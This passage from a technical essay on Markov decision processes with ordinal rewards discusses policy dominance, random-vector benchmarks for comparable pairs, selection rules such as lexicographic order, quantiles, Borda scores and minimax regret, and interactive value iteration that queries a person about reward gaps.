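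The exception is a problem with two levels and equal totals, where every pair of policies is comparable, so all the survivors have the same counts. Weng proves a version for processes that stop, where totals can differ. If one level is worth 0 and the other has a known sign, changing the second level's value from $r$ to another value $r'$ of the same sign multiplies the value of every policy by the positive number $r'/r$, so the ranking stays the same.

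### A benchmark for random pairs

For more levels, a simple random model shows how often two policies would be comparable if nothing were known about the MDP. The model is only an illustration. Let $Z_i = N_i - N'_i$ be the difference between two policies' counts of $r_i$. The differences add up to 0, and their running sums are the differences in cumulative counts. Suppose every reordering of the differences is equally likely, and no run of consecutive differences adds up to 0 unless it includes all of them.

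Now arrange the differences in a circle and choose where to start adding. The differences $(2, -3, 1)$ give three possibilities.

| Order of the differences | Running sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, -3, 1)$ | 2, −1, 0 | Incomparable |
| $(-3, 1, 2)$ | −3, −2, 0 | Second policy dominates |
| $(1, 2, -3)$ | 1, 3, 0 | First policy dominates |

With $n$ levels, exactly one of the $n$ starting points makes the first policy dominate. As we go round the circle, the running sum has a single lowest point. If we start just after it, the sum stays above 0 until the circle is complete, but from any other starting point the sum falls below 0 at the lowest point. All $n$ starting points are equally likely, so the first policy dominates with probability $1/n$. By the same argument with the highest point, the second policy dominates with probability $1/n$.

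A pair is therefore comparable with probability $2/n$, which is 1 for two levels, $2/3$ for three, $1/2$ for four and $1/5$ for ten. *Occupation times and areas derived from random sampling* (2024) contains a proof of this kind for random walks that return to 0.

Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024), in *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*, prove the $1/n$ result for two probability vectors drawn independently from any continuous distribution that is symmetric in the components. They study the cumulative order because it describes which physical states a restricted set of operations can convert into which others. Their proof uses a theorem of Sparre Andersen, which also shows that the number of levels at which the first vector is ahead is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $n-1$.

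For ten levels, one policy is ahead in all nine comparisons with probability 1/10. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the probability would be 1/512. Leads tend to persist because each cumulative count includes all the earlier ones.

Cunden and colleagues also calculate how often one vector nearly dominates another. If both are uniformly random, the first has at least a fraction $t$ of the second's cumulative count at every level with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)\,t$. When the worst reward is worth 0, a policy's value is a sum of its first $n-1$ cumulative counts with non-negative weights, so the first policy is then guaranteed at least a fraction $t$ of the second's value. With ten levels, the probability that one policy is guaranteed at least 90% of another's value is 0.19, compared with 0.1 for full dominance. Accepting a loss of up to 10% would nearly double the chance that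 one policy can replace another.

The benchmark depends on treating the reward levels alike. Suppose instead that every policy earns each reward at least as often as any worse one. Reordering the differences between two policies' counts could then violate this condition, so the argument fails. *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* (2020) proves that for uniformly random vectors satisfying the condition, the probability that one of a pair dominates the other still tends to 0 as the number of levels grows.

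### A chain in which nothing is dominated

The policies of one MDP share the same transition probabilities and reward placements, so policies that collect more of one reward often collect systematically less of another. Two small examples show how far this can move the share of comparable pairs from the two-thirds benchmark for three levels.

In both chains, the process passes through $T$ stages with a discount factor of 0.5, and the planner chooses one of two actions at each stage. The choice doesn't affect later stages. In the first chain, one action earns the middle reward and the other earns the worst. Every plan has $C_1 = 0$, so plans differ only in $C_2$ and any two are comparable. The plan that always earns the middle reward eliminates all the others.

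In the second chain, the safe action earns the middle reward, and the risky one has an even chance of the best and the worst. Let $W$ be the total discounted count and $\rho$ the part of it that comes from risky stages. Then

$$C_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad C_2 = W - \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad C_1 + C_2 = W.$$

Any increase in $C_1$ reduces $C_2$ by the same amount. The stages have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so no two plans have the same $\rho$. Therefore, none of the $2^T$ deterministic plans dominates another. With ten stages, there are 1,024 plans, and none of the 523,776 pairs is comparable.

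Yet the planner needs only two of these plans. If we scale the rewards so that $u_1 = 1$ and $u_3 = 0$, the value of a plan is $Wu_2 + \rho\,(0.5 - u_2)$. Always taking the risk is optimal when $u_2 \le 0.5$, and always playing safe is optimal when $u_2 \ge 0.5$, so these two plans form a covering set.

The number is large partly because rewards are discounted. Without discounting, only the number of risky stages matters, so the 1,024 plans have just 11 different counting vectors.

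The planner could make the plans comparable by merging reward levels, but the result depends on which levels are merged. Treating the best and middle rewards as equal makes the all-safe plan dominate, while treating the middle and worst as equal makes the all-risky plan dominate. Merging adjacent levels never stops a policy from being weakly dominated, because it only removes one of the inequalities that dominance requires. But it assumes that the difference between the merged levels doesn't matter, and in this chain the choice of plan depends on that assumption.

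### Which survivors can another test remove?

Many policies can survive for two reasons. Each may be the only optimal policy for some admissible reward function, in which case no valid test can remove any of them without more information about the rewards. Or they may survive because the planner compares policies one at a time, in which case using mixtures or a covering set can remove them.

In the second chain, the other 1,022 plans are optimal only at $u_2 = 0.5$, where every plan ties. Like the earlier policy M, they pass the mixture test, but a covering set can leave them out.

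A small change makes all 1,022 plans that switch between safe and risky fail the mixture test. Suppose each switch has a 0.0005 probability of replacing the reward the plan would have earned at that stage with the worst one. These losses are smaller than the gaps between plans, so still no plan dominates another. But a mixture of the two plans that never switch now strictly dominates every plan that does.

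Real disagreement appears when the probabilities differ between stages. In a three-stage example, the risky action earns the best reward with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and otherwise the worst. The discount factor is still 0.5.

| Stages where the plan takes the risk | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.75 | Best when $u_2 > 0.75$ |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 1.6875 | Best when $0.5 < u_2 < 0.75$ |
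| 2 and 3 | 0.4375 | 1.4375 | Best when $0.25 < u_2 < 0.5$ |
| All | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | Best when $u_2 < 0.25$ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Only a mixture dominates it |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Only a mixture dominates it |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | Another plan dominates it |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | Another plan dominates it |

Pairwise comparison removes two of the eight plans, and the mixture test removes two more. For instance, an equal mixture of the second and third plans in the table has cumulative counts $(0.3125, 1.5625)$, so it strictly dominates the plan that takes the risk only at stage 2. Each of the other four plans is uniquely best over some range of $u_2$, so the planner can't eliminate any of them without learning more about the middle reward.

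In such a chain, the best plan takes the risk at exactly those stages where the chance of the best reward exceeds $u_2$. Ten stages with ten different chances therefore require 11 plans out of 1,024. The number stays small because only one value is unknown and no choice affects a later stage.

### From comparable pairs to survivors

The share of comparable pairs doesn't determine how many policies survive. If one policy out of 1,000 dominates all the others and no other pair is comparable, only 0.2% of pairs are comparable, but elimination leaves a single policy. Suppose instead that 500 of the policies are incomparable with each other, each dominates all of the remaining 500, and any two of those remaining 500 are comparable. About 75% of pairs are then comparable, but half of the policies survive.

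Mathematicians have studied the number of survivors directly for random vectors. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, trace this work back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. The usual model draws $m$ vectors with $d$ independent, continuous components. One given vector then dominates another with probability $2^{-d}$. For fixed $d$ and large $m$, the expected number of undominated vectors grows like

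$$\frac{(\log m)^{d-1}}{(d-1)!},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, use this as the starting point for their study of larger $d$. An ordinal problem with $n$ levels and equal totals has $d = n - 1$ comparisons.

Dependence between components can change this growth from a power of $\log m$ to a power of $m$. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) compares vectors with independent components to vectors drawn uniformly from a simplex, where the components are non-negative and add up to at most 1. In the simplex, a large value in one component leaves less room for the others, and the expected number of survivors grows like $m^{(d-1)/d}$. The paper's formulas give the following expected numbers of survivors among 1,000 vectors.

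| Reward levels | Comparisons | Independent components | Components that compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 3 | 29 | 242 |
| 5 | 4 | 76 | 496 |
| 6 | 5 | 157 | 717 |

Neither column describes cumulative counts exactly, because $C_2$ is never smaller than $C_1$. If the counting vectors are uniformly random, the cumulative counts tend to rise together, so fewer vectors survive. For three levels, integrating over all possible vectors gives about $0.5\log m + 1$ expected survivors, or between four and five out of 1,000. With ten levels, an average of about 100 of the other 999 vectors dominate a given one, compared with about two if the nine components were independent.

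An MDP may resemble either case. Policies that waste time have lower cumulative counts at several levels, so many pairs are comparable. Policies that take risks get the best reward more often but middling rewards less often. Their cumulative counts can then be higher than another policy's at some levels and lower at others, which leaves the pair incomparable. The chain with even odds is the extreme case of this trade-off.

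When the components are independent, dominance eliminates almost nothing once there are enough of them. Ilienko and Jin prove that if $d$ exceeds $(2/\log 2)\log m$, or about $2.885\log m$, by a margin that grows with $m$, the probability that some vector dominates another tends to 0. For 1,000 vectors this formula gives about 20 components, at which the expected number of dominating pairs is slightly below one. Most vectors survive with far fewer components. By the recursion in Hwang and Tsai's paper, the expected number of survivors among 1,000 is about 401 for seven components and 661 for nine.

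The $1/n$ benchmark gives a very different result for the same number of comparisons. With 21 levels, it predicts more than 47,000 dominating pairs among 1,000 policies. One should therefore check how the cumulative counts depend on each other before applying warnings about elimination in high dimensions to ordinal rewards.

Even when most vectors are incomparable, a few may eliminate many others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that when $d$ is between about $2.32\log m$ and $2.46\log m$, the number of dominated vectors varies from sample to sample mainly because a sample occasionally contains a vector that is unusually good in every component and so dominates many others. A planner who finds a policy with such a vector early can avoid many comparisons.

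A single policy can eliminate all the others only if it has the highest cumulative count at every level. *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* (Bisi, Cunden and colleagues, 2026) studies the vector formed from these highest values. Among 1,000 uniformly random vectors with three levels, the highest share of $r_1$ averages about 0.972, and the highest combined share of $r_1$ and $r_2$ averages about 0.9995. In large samples, the amounts by which these two maxima fall short of 1 become independent after rescaling, so there is little reason to expect the same vector to achieve both.

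### Evidence from MDPs

Published experiments usually count potentially optimal policies under other kinds of reward uncertainty, so they give little direct evidence about ordinal rewards. They do show that very many policies can remain when the possible reward functions differ substantially. When Regan and Boutilier gave each state-action pair its own uncertain reward, some MDPs with three to seven states and five actions had more than 1,000 potentially optimal policies. There were usually far more such policies than state-action pairs, which numbered from 15 to 35.

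The sets can be small when fewer rewards are unknown, but in the πWitness experiments they reached thousands of policies at eight reward dimensions. Regan and Boutilier (2011) conclude that there are generally too many potentially optimal policies for a planner to benefit fully from using them all.

A planner can estimate the share of comparable pairs in a particular MDP by drawing policies at random and comparing their cumulative counts. With 1,000 independently drawn pairs, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points at 95% confidence. Since this share doesn't determine the number of survivors, the planner should also run the mixture test on the policies left after pairwise elimination. If the mixture test and the search for a covering set remove few policies, only more information about the rewards will reduce the list further.

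## How is one policy chosen from those that remain?

When several policies remain after elimination, the planner can pick one by a fixed rule or ask someone for more information about the rewards. A fixed rule needs no more information, but it has to assume how large the rewards are, and different rules assume different sizes. The four policies below come from the earlier list with four reward levels and a total count of 10.

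| Policy | Counting vector | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | (4, 1, 1, 4) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $\pi_3$ | (1, 6, 2, 1) | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| $\pi_4$ | (0, 4, 6, 0) | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| $\pi_5$ | (2, 3, 2, 3) | 2 | 5 | 7 |

No single policy dominates any of these, although a mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ dominates $\pi_5$.

### Lexicographic order

The simplest rule, lexicographic order, picks the policy with the highest count of the best reward and uses the next level only to break a tie. It ranks $N$ above $N'$ if $N_i > N'_i$ at the first level $i$ where the two differ. On this list it picks $\pi_1$.

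When the counting vectors have equal totals, this rule never picks a strictly dominated policy. The first level at which two counting vectors differ is also the first at which their cumulative vectors differ. A dominating policy must have the larger count at that level, so the rule prefers it. If the list of policies is finite, the policy the rule picks is also potentially optimal, because it has the highest value when the rewards are $1, \varepsilon, \varepsilon^2, \dots, 0$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

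Weng finds this kind of preference questionable because it allows no compensation between levels. It ranks a single $r_1$ above a hundred $r_2$, which few people would accept. The order of the rewards also gives no reason to start from the top. A planner who minimises the worst reward first, then the next worst, also never picks a dominated policy, but chooses $\pi_4$. This approach would suit the cautious robot operator described earlier.

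### Beating a benchmark

Weng proposes comparing each policy with a benchmark, a vector of counts $B = (B_1, \dots, B_n)$ that the planner considers a sensible standard. If the worst level counts as neutral, a policy's score is

$$\varphi_B(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} N_k\,(B_k + \dots + B_{n-1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} B_i\,C_i.$$

The score counts the pairs of one policy reward and one benchmark reward in which the policy's reward is at least as good. It leaves out pairs in which the benchmark earns $r_n$, but these would add the same number to every policy's score. With equal totals, the policy with the highest score is therefore the one most likely to match or beat the benchmark when we draw one reward at random from each.

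Suppose the planner currently uses $\pi_4$ and takes it as the benchmark. The score is then $4C_2 + 6C_3$, which is 82 for $\pi_3$, 76 for $\pi_4$, 62 for $\pi_5$ and 56 for $\pi_1$. A random reward from $\pi_3$ is at least as good as one from $\pi_4$ in 82% of cases, so the planner switches to $\pi_3$.

The second form of the score is the staircase formula for a policy's value, with $B_i$ in place of the step $u_i - u_{i+1}$, so choosing a benchmark means choosing the gaps between the rewards. Weng also proves that any numbers in the right order correspond to some benchmark. Once the planner has a benchmark, it can solve an ordinary MDP with standard algorithms.

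People may find it easier to supply a benchmark than numerical rewards. Weng suggests using a single level, a probability distribution over levels, a history or a policy as the benchmark. For the robot on hostile ground, the operator could mark an acceptable path and count how often each risk level occurs on it. For a computer-controlled player in a strategy game, the benchmark could be the recorded play of a good human player. Counts from a history or policy depend on the starting state, so the rewards they imply do too.

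If the benchmark includes every reward level above the worst, all the weights are positive and a strictly dominated policy can't have the best score. If the benchmark never earns $r_i$, the score doesn't depend on $C_i$, and a dominated policy can tie for the best score.

My main doubt about such a rule would be whether frequency can stand in for importance.

A benchmark that often earns $r_2$ makes the gap between $r_2$ and $r_3$ large, but how often a reward occurs is little evidence of how much better it is than the next. The choice of policy also depends on how ties are counted. If the benchmark always earns $r_3$, the rule maximises $C_3$ and picks $\pi_4$ when ties count as wins, but maximises $C_2$ and picks $\pi_3$ when only strict wins count.

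Weng also recommends the method when the rewards are known but the policy will run only once or a few times, using the ordinary optimal policy as the benchmark. This recommendation seems doubtful because the score depends only on expected counts and so does not account for risk.

### Quantiles

With a benchmark that always earns $r_i$, we choose the policy with the largest share $C_i/C_n$ of rewards at least as good as $r_i$. Weng later proposed a quantile rule, which fixes a share $\tau$ instead of a reward level. A policy's $\tau$-quantile is the best level $r_i$ for which $C_i/C_n \ge \tau$, and the rule chooses the policy with the best $\tau$-quantile.

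With $\tau = 0.6$, the quantile is $r_2$ for $\pi_3$ and $r_3$ for the other three policies, so $\pi_3$ is chosen. With $\tau = 0.95$, only the quantile of $\pi_4$ reaches $r_3$, so $\pi_4$ is chosen.

To apply the rule to a whole MDP, the planner can maximise $C_1$, then $C_2$, and so on, stopping when the maximum reaches the share $\tau$. Each step solves an ordinary MDP, so a deterministic policy is enough for a given starting state. But the best achievable level can differ between starting states, and there may be no single policy that is best from all of them.

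A dominated policy never has a better quantile than the policy that dominates it, but it can have the same one. The best reward makes up exactly 30% of the total count for $\pi_2$, whose counts are $(3, 1, 1, 5)$. With $\tau = 0.3$, $\pi_2$ ties with $\pi_1$, which strictly dominates it. The planner can avoid choosing $\pi_2$ by breaking ties in favor of the largest sum of cumulative counts. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* noted in 2015 that nobody had yet tested the benchmark rule or the quantile rule experimentally.

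### Direct contests

Without a benchmark, the planner could compare the policies two at a time, preferring the one more likely to give the better reward when one reward is drawn from each. A policy that strictly dominates another is always preferred to it under this rule. In the list above, $\pi_3$ is preferred to each of the other three.

In general, however, there may be no overall winner. Weng adapts an example from Perny and Pomerol with five reward levels and a total of 100:

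| Vector | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

P beats Q with probability 0.51, because $r_2$ is better than $r_3$. Q beats R with probability 0.51, because $r_3$ is better than $r_4$. But R beats P with probability 0.74, because R wins whenever it draws $r_1$, and also when it draws $r_4$ and P draws $r_5$. Whichever policy the planner picks, another is more likely than not to beat it.

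The cycle depends on counting every pair. The formula for $\varphi$ omits pairs in which the benchmark earns the worst level, which is harmless when the benchmark is fixed. But when two policies are compared directly, each is the other's benchmark, and omitting those pairs would make P beat R.

### Scores against all the alternatives

Averaging the contests removes the cycle. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give each action $a$ the score

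$$B(a) = \frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{b \ne a} \left[\Pr(X_a > X_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(X_a = X_b)\right],$$

where $X_a$ is a reward drawn from the outcomes seen after $a$. They call this the Borda score, after a voting method. Their algorithm plays games by simulating many possible continuations. In a platform game where the player must jump over deadly gaps, the usual version averages numerical rewards, so a few deaths can make standing still look better than jumping. The ordinal version jumps if jumping turns out better more often than worse.

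Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that the score ranks a medical treatment that heals 51% of patients and kills 49% above no treatment, because it takes no account of how bad death is. They propose comparing actions first on a coarse scale, such as one that separates only death from survival. They use a statistical test to remove actions that do significantly worse on that scale, then choose among the rest using a finer scale. This works for the treatment example, but someone has to choose the coarse scale, and that choice adds information about the gaps between rewards.

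The score also depends on the other policies on the list, including dominated ones. Between Q and R alone, Q wins by 0.51 to 0.49. Adding a policy with the counts $(0, 49, 0, 51, 0)$, which R strictly dominates, leaves Q's score at 0.51 but raises R's to about 0.555, so R wins. A planner who uses this rule should therefore eliminate dominated policies before computing any scores.

When the planner scores complete policies with exact probabilities, a dominated policy always scores lower than the one that dominates it. This is no longer guaranteed if the planner scores the actions in each state separately, as in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019). Their program learns the discounted frequencies of the reward levels for each action in each state, then ranks the actions by their average chance of beating the others in that state.

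Suppose the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and a single action then leads to one of three reward levels with these probabilities:

| State | Action | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$ | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.515 |
| 1 | $d$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 2 | $c$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5125 |
| 2 | $d$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4875 |

Action $c$ has the higher score in both states, but always taking $d$ strictly dominates always taking $c$. The average probabilities are $(0.45, 0.15, 0.40)$ for $d$ and $(0.425, 0.15, 0.425)$ for $c$. This happens because each contest implies its own reward gaps. In state 1 most outcomes are good, so the step from $r_2$ to $r_1$ decides most contests, whereas in state 2 most are bad, so the step from $r_3$ to $r_2$ matters more.

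### Minimax regret

Minimax regret keeps all the admissible reward functions in play and limits how much the planner can lose. It picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the policy's worst possible shortfall from the optimal value:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{u}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \big[V_{\pi'}(u) - V_{\pi}(u)\big].$$

If the result is $\delta$, no other policy can turn out to be better by more than $\delta$, whatever the true rewards are.

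The general problem is NP-hard, a result that *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* credits to Xu and Mannor (2009). With ordinal rewards and no further constraints, though, it is much easier. Like the error of a partial set of policies, a policy's regret is largest at a corner of the admissible set, and here the corners are the $n-1$ threshold rewards. Maximum regret is therefore the policy's largest shortfall in any cumulative count,

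$$\max_{i<n}\ \big(C_i^{\max} - C_i\big),$$

where $C_i^{\max}$ is the highest value of $C_i$ that any policy achieves. The planner can find these values by solving $n-1$ ordinary MDPs, and then find the best randomised policy with one linear program. Hard cases need reward sets with many corners, such as separate intervals for 20 rewards, which have $2^{20}$. For general reward sets, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair.

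In the list above, the highest cumulative counts are 4, 7 and 10. The maximum regret is 4 for $\pi_1$ and $\pi_4$, and 3 for $\pi_3$ and $\pi_5$. A planner who minimises maximum regret could therefore choose $\pi_5$, which is not optimal for any admissible reward. If the planner can randomise, following $\pi_1$ with probability 1/3 and $\pi_3$ with probability 2/3 reduces the maximum regret to 2.

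The rule can also pick a strictly dominated policy in a tie. A policy with the counts $(1, 5, 3, 1)$ has a maximum regret of 3, the same as $\pi_3$, which strictly dominates it. Both fall short by 3 on $C_1$, and the other levels don't affect the maximum. Breaking ties by the sum of cumulative counts solves this too.

A more serious difficulty is that the choice depends on the scale of the rewards, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is better, but it changes the size of the regrets. The figures above assume $u_1 = 1$ and $u_4 = 0$. If the planner keeps $u_4 = 0 $ but makes the four values sum to 1, the threshold rewards become $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$. The maximum regret is then 4/3 for $\pi_1$, 2 for $\pi_5$, 3 for $\pi_3$ and 4 for $\pi_4$, so the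 planner now chooses $\pi_1$.

An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy with the highest value under the least favorable reward function. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* criticises it as too conservative. Maximin also gives an odd result with ordered rewards on the scale from 0 to 1, where the least favorable case is always that only $r_1$ is worth more than 0. It therefore picks $\pi_1$, which earns the worst reward more often than any other policy on the list.

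### Asking a person during planning

All these rules settle the reward gaps without consulting anyone. Interactive value iteration, the method of Weng and Zanuttini, asks about the gaps only when the calculation can't continue without an answer. Like the backwards method described earlier, it plans with one step left, then with two, and so on, but it stores only one counting vector for each state and stops when the vectors hardly change. In each round it computes a vector for every action,

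$$v = e_{i(s,a)} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{s'},$$

where $v_{s'}$ is the vector stored for state $s'$ in the previous round. It compares each action's vector $v$ with the best one found so far in that state, $v'$, as follows:

1. Compare the cumulative counts. If one vector dominates, keep it.
2. Otherwise, test K-dominance in both directions, using everything known about the rewards so far.
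3. If neither vector K-dominates the other, ask a person which of the two bags of rewards they prefer.
4. Keep the preferred vector. If it is $v$, add the constraint $(v - v')\cdot u \ge 0$ to $K$, and if it is $v'$, add the reverse.

In the two-state example with discount factor 0.5, suppose the middle reward is worth 0.78 to the person, who doesn't know this number. In the first round, action $b$ earns the best reward in state 1 and $a$ earns the middle one, so $b$ dominates. In the second round, $a$ has the vector $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and $b$ has $(1.25, 0, 0.25)$. The value of $b$ minus the value of $a$ is $0.75 - u_2$, which could be positive or negative, so both dominance tests fail and the planner asks the person which bag of rewards they prefer. The person prefers $a$'s because 0.78 is greater than 0.75, and the constraint $u_2 \ge 0.75$ is added to $K$.

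In the third round, the vectors are $(0.25, 1.5, 0)$ and $(1.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. Their difference is $1 - 1.25u_2$, which is positive when $u_2 < 0.8$ and negative when $u_2 > 0.8$, so the planner asks again. The person prefers $b$'s bag, which adds the constraint $u_2 \le 0.8$. The threshold stays at 0.8 in later rounds, so the planner can settle every comparison by K-dominance. It ends with $b$, the optimal action for this person, after two questions.

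The first question, about 0.75, turned out to be unnecessary. The planner asked it because its counts covered only two steps, but only the threshold of 0.8 matters when the process never ends.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. It doesn't grow with the number of policies because in each round the planner compares each action's vector with only one other vector, which takes at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ questions. For 100 states and 5 actions, that is 400 per round. The actual number is much lower because one answer often settles many later comparisons. In random MDPs of this size with 10 reward levels, the original method asked about 80 questions in total.

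### Asking fewer questions

Eighty questions is still a lot for one person to answer. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert and colleagues make three changes to the method.

The first step is to delay the questions until the planner has computed the vectors of all actions and removed the dominated ones. If one action dominates two others, nobody needs to say which of those two is better.

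They then collect the open questions from all states and ask the most informative one first. They tried three ways to measure how informative a question is. The first counts how many other open questions the less helpful answer would eliminate. Scoring a single question this way can take $4(N-1)$ linear programs when $N$ questions are open. The second reuses the minimum values from the K-dominance tests to estimate how much of the admissible set each answer would remove. The third draws 5,000 admissible reward functions at random and favors the question that divides them most evenly. All three worked about equally well, with random sampling slightly ahead.

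Finally, they tolerate small errors in the early rounds, using the shrinking tolerance described earlier.

They tested the changes on two applications, averaging over 20 runs. The first is an autonomic computing problem in which a system assigns three units of resources to two servers as demand changes, which gives 90 states and 10 actions. The second is a version of the COACH assistance problem described earlier.

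| Version | Questions, autonomic computing | Questions, assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also ranked by informativeness | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also tolerating early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Together, the changes remove 65% of the questions in the first problem and 58% in the second. Delaying alone accounts for most of the reduction in both, and it has no downside for the person.

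In random MDPs with 300 states, 5 actions and 10 levels, the number of questions fell from about 120 to about 40. Tolerating early errors helped more in these MDPs than ranking the questions did, which surprised Gilbert and colleagues.

The number of questions depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states. This makes sense because each level adds an unknown value, while another state only adds comparisons that depend on the same values, so an answer about one state often settles a comparison in another. This suggests that a modeller who wants fewer questions should look for reward levels to merge before simplifying the state space.

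Delaying the questions further would reduce the number needed. In a preliminary test with 50 states, 5 actions and 10 levels, Gilbert and colleagues waited three rounds before asking any and needed only about 25. But the planner must then store several vectors per state, and these sets can grow very quickly, as they do when building policies backwards. Alizadeh and colleagues delay all questions until they have computed an approximate set of candidate policies.

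### Wrong answers

Interactive value iteration treats every answer as certain. Suppose that in the two-state example the middle reward is worth 0.9 to the person, so $a$ is optimal, but they answer the first question wrongly. The planner then records $u_2 \le 0.75$. This constraint settles all later comparisons in favor of $b$, so the planner never asks again. It ends with a policy worth 1.6 instead of 1.8, and the calculation does not reveal the mistake.

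Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier warn in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* that wrong answers can make the set of admissible rewards collapse. In interactive value iteration the set can't become empty, because the planner asks a question only if both answers are still possible. The greater danger, as in the example, is that the set stays consistent but no longer contains the true rewards.

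Their solution is to model the errors. The probability that the person prefers $N$ to $N'$ is

$$\Pr(N \succ N') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-c \sum_i (N_i - N'_i)\,u_i\big)},$$

where $c$ measures the person's precision. If $c = 0$ the answers are random, and as $c$ grows they become reliable. Errors are most likely when the two bags have almost the same value. With $c = 10$, the person in the example would get the first question wrong about 18% of the time, because the bags differ in value by only 0.15.

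The planner chooses the reward values that best fit all the answers so far. It then refits them to many random resamples of those answers to estimate how uncertain they are. If the fitted values predict a comparison with high confidence, the planner uses that prediction. Otherwise, it requests an answer. A wrong answer no longer rules anything out permanently, because later answers can outweigh it.

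Weng and colleagues combined this model with Q-learning, a method that learns action values from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. In random MDPs, the program queried the tutor in between 8% and 20% of comparisons, and the average loss was below 1% compared with learning from the true rewards. The program ran for 100,000 steps, and its pseudocode makes at least one comparison per step, so even 8% means at least 8,000 queries, more than any person would answer. The description of the experiments also gives no error rate for the simulated tutor, so it is hard to judge how much unreliability the method can handle.

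### Easier questions

A program with a hidden reward function can easily compare 1.25 of one reward and 0.25 of another with a different combination. A person finds this much harder, especially with ten levels and fractional counts. Asking fewer questions may not help if each one is too confusing to answer well.

One option is to ask about a single reward at a time. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses bound queries, which ask whether a reward is worth at least some number $b$. The planner can rephrase each query as a choice between gambles, so the person doesn't have to think in numbers. For $u_2 \ge 0.8$, this is the earlier choice between the middle reward for certain and an 80% chance of the best.

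Another way to choose is to ask the user to compare whole policies. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with $k$ objectives and unknown non-negative weights. Users say which of two policies they prefer, or answer "indistinguishable" if the policies differ in value by at most $\epsilon$. The number of questions grows in proportion to $k\log(k/\epsilon)$ and does not depend on the number of states.

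The method carries over to ordered rewards if the objectives are the cumulative counts $C_1, \dots, C_{n-1}$, since the weights are then the reward gaps. It requires a "do nothing" policy with value zero, here one that always earns the worst reward. The planner selects a few policies whose vectors are linearly independent and compares their values by binary search. For example, the user might choose between policy $a$ and a gamble that runs policy $b$ with probability 0.9 and does nothing otherwise. The planner then adjusts the probability until the user is indifferent between the two.

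In the two-state example with $u_2 = 0.78$, always taking $a$ is worth 1.56 and always taking $b$ is worth 1.6. The search therefore ends near a probability of 0.975, from which the planner can calculate $u_2$. But the planner could have chosen between the two policies with a single comparison, as long as the user could perceive a difference of 0.04. Learning all the gaps makes more sense when the planner will reuse them for other problems.

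The guarantee is also fairly loose. The bound on the loss in value grows with the cube root of $\epsilon$, so making the user's answers 1,000 times more precise reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

People can't easily judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so Shao and colleagues show it as at most $k+1$ possible histories with a weight for each. For example, a route planner could show that driving takes 40 minutes in 90% of cases and three hours in the other 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. They prove that $k+1$ weighted histories are enough to reproduce a policy's expected counts exactly, and give an efficient algorithm to find them. However, the spread of results across these histories can differ from the spread of the policy's actual results, so someone who dislikes risk may respond to the wrong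 amount of it.

Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, argue that people find it natural to say what they would do in a particular situation. In the two-state example, a person who says that $b$ is the best action in state 1 tells the planner that $u_2 \le 0.8$, without comparing any bags. The person can also say which result they hope for. For example, a driver might choose a longer road hoping to see a canyon, knowing that rain could hide it. A navigation system that knows the reason can return to the shorter road after the canyon.

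They tested advice on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, using minimax regret to choose a policy after each piece of advice. When the user corrected the current policy one action at a time, fewer than 10 corrections gave better results than an average of 17 given all at once. This was because the user made each correction to a policy that already took the earlier ones into account. In other MDPs, built so that a few unknown rewards create a lot of uncertainty, correcting one action at a time did badly, while giving all the advice at once worked very well, as hoped.

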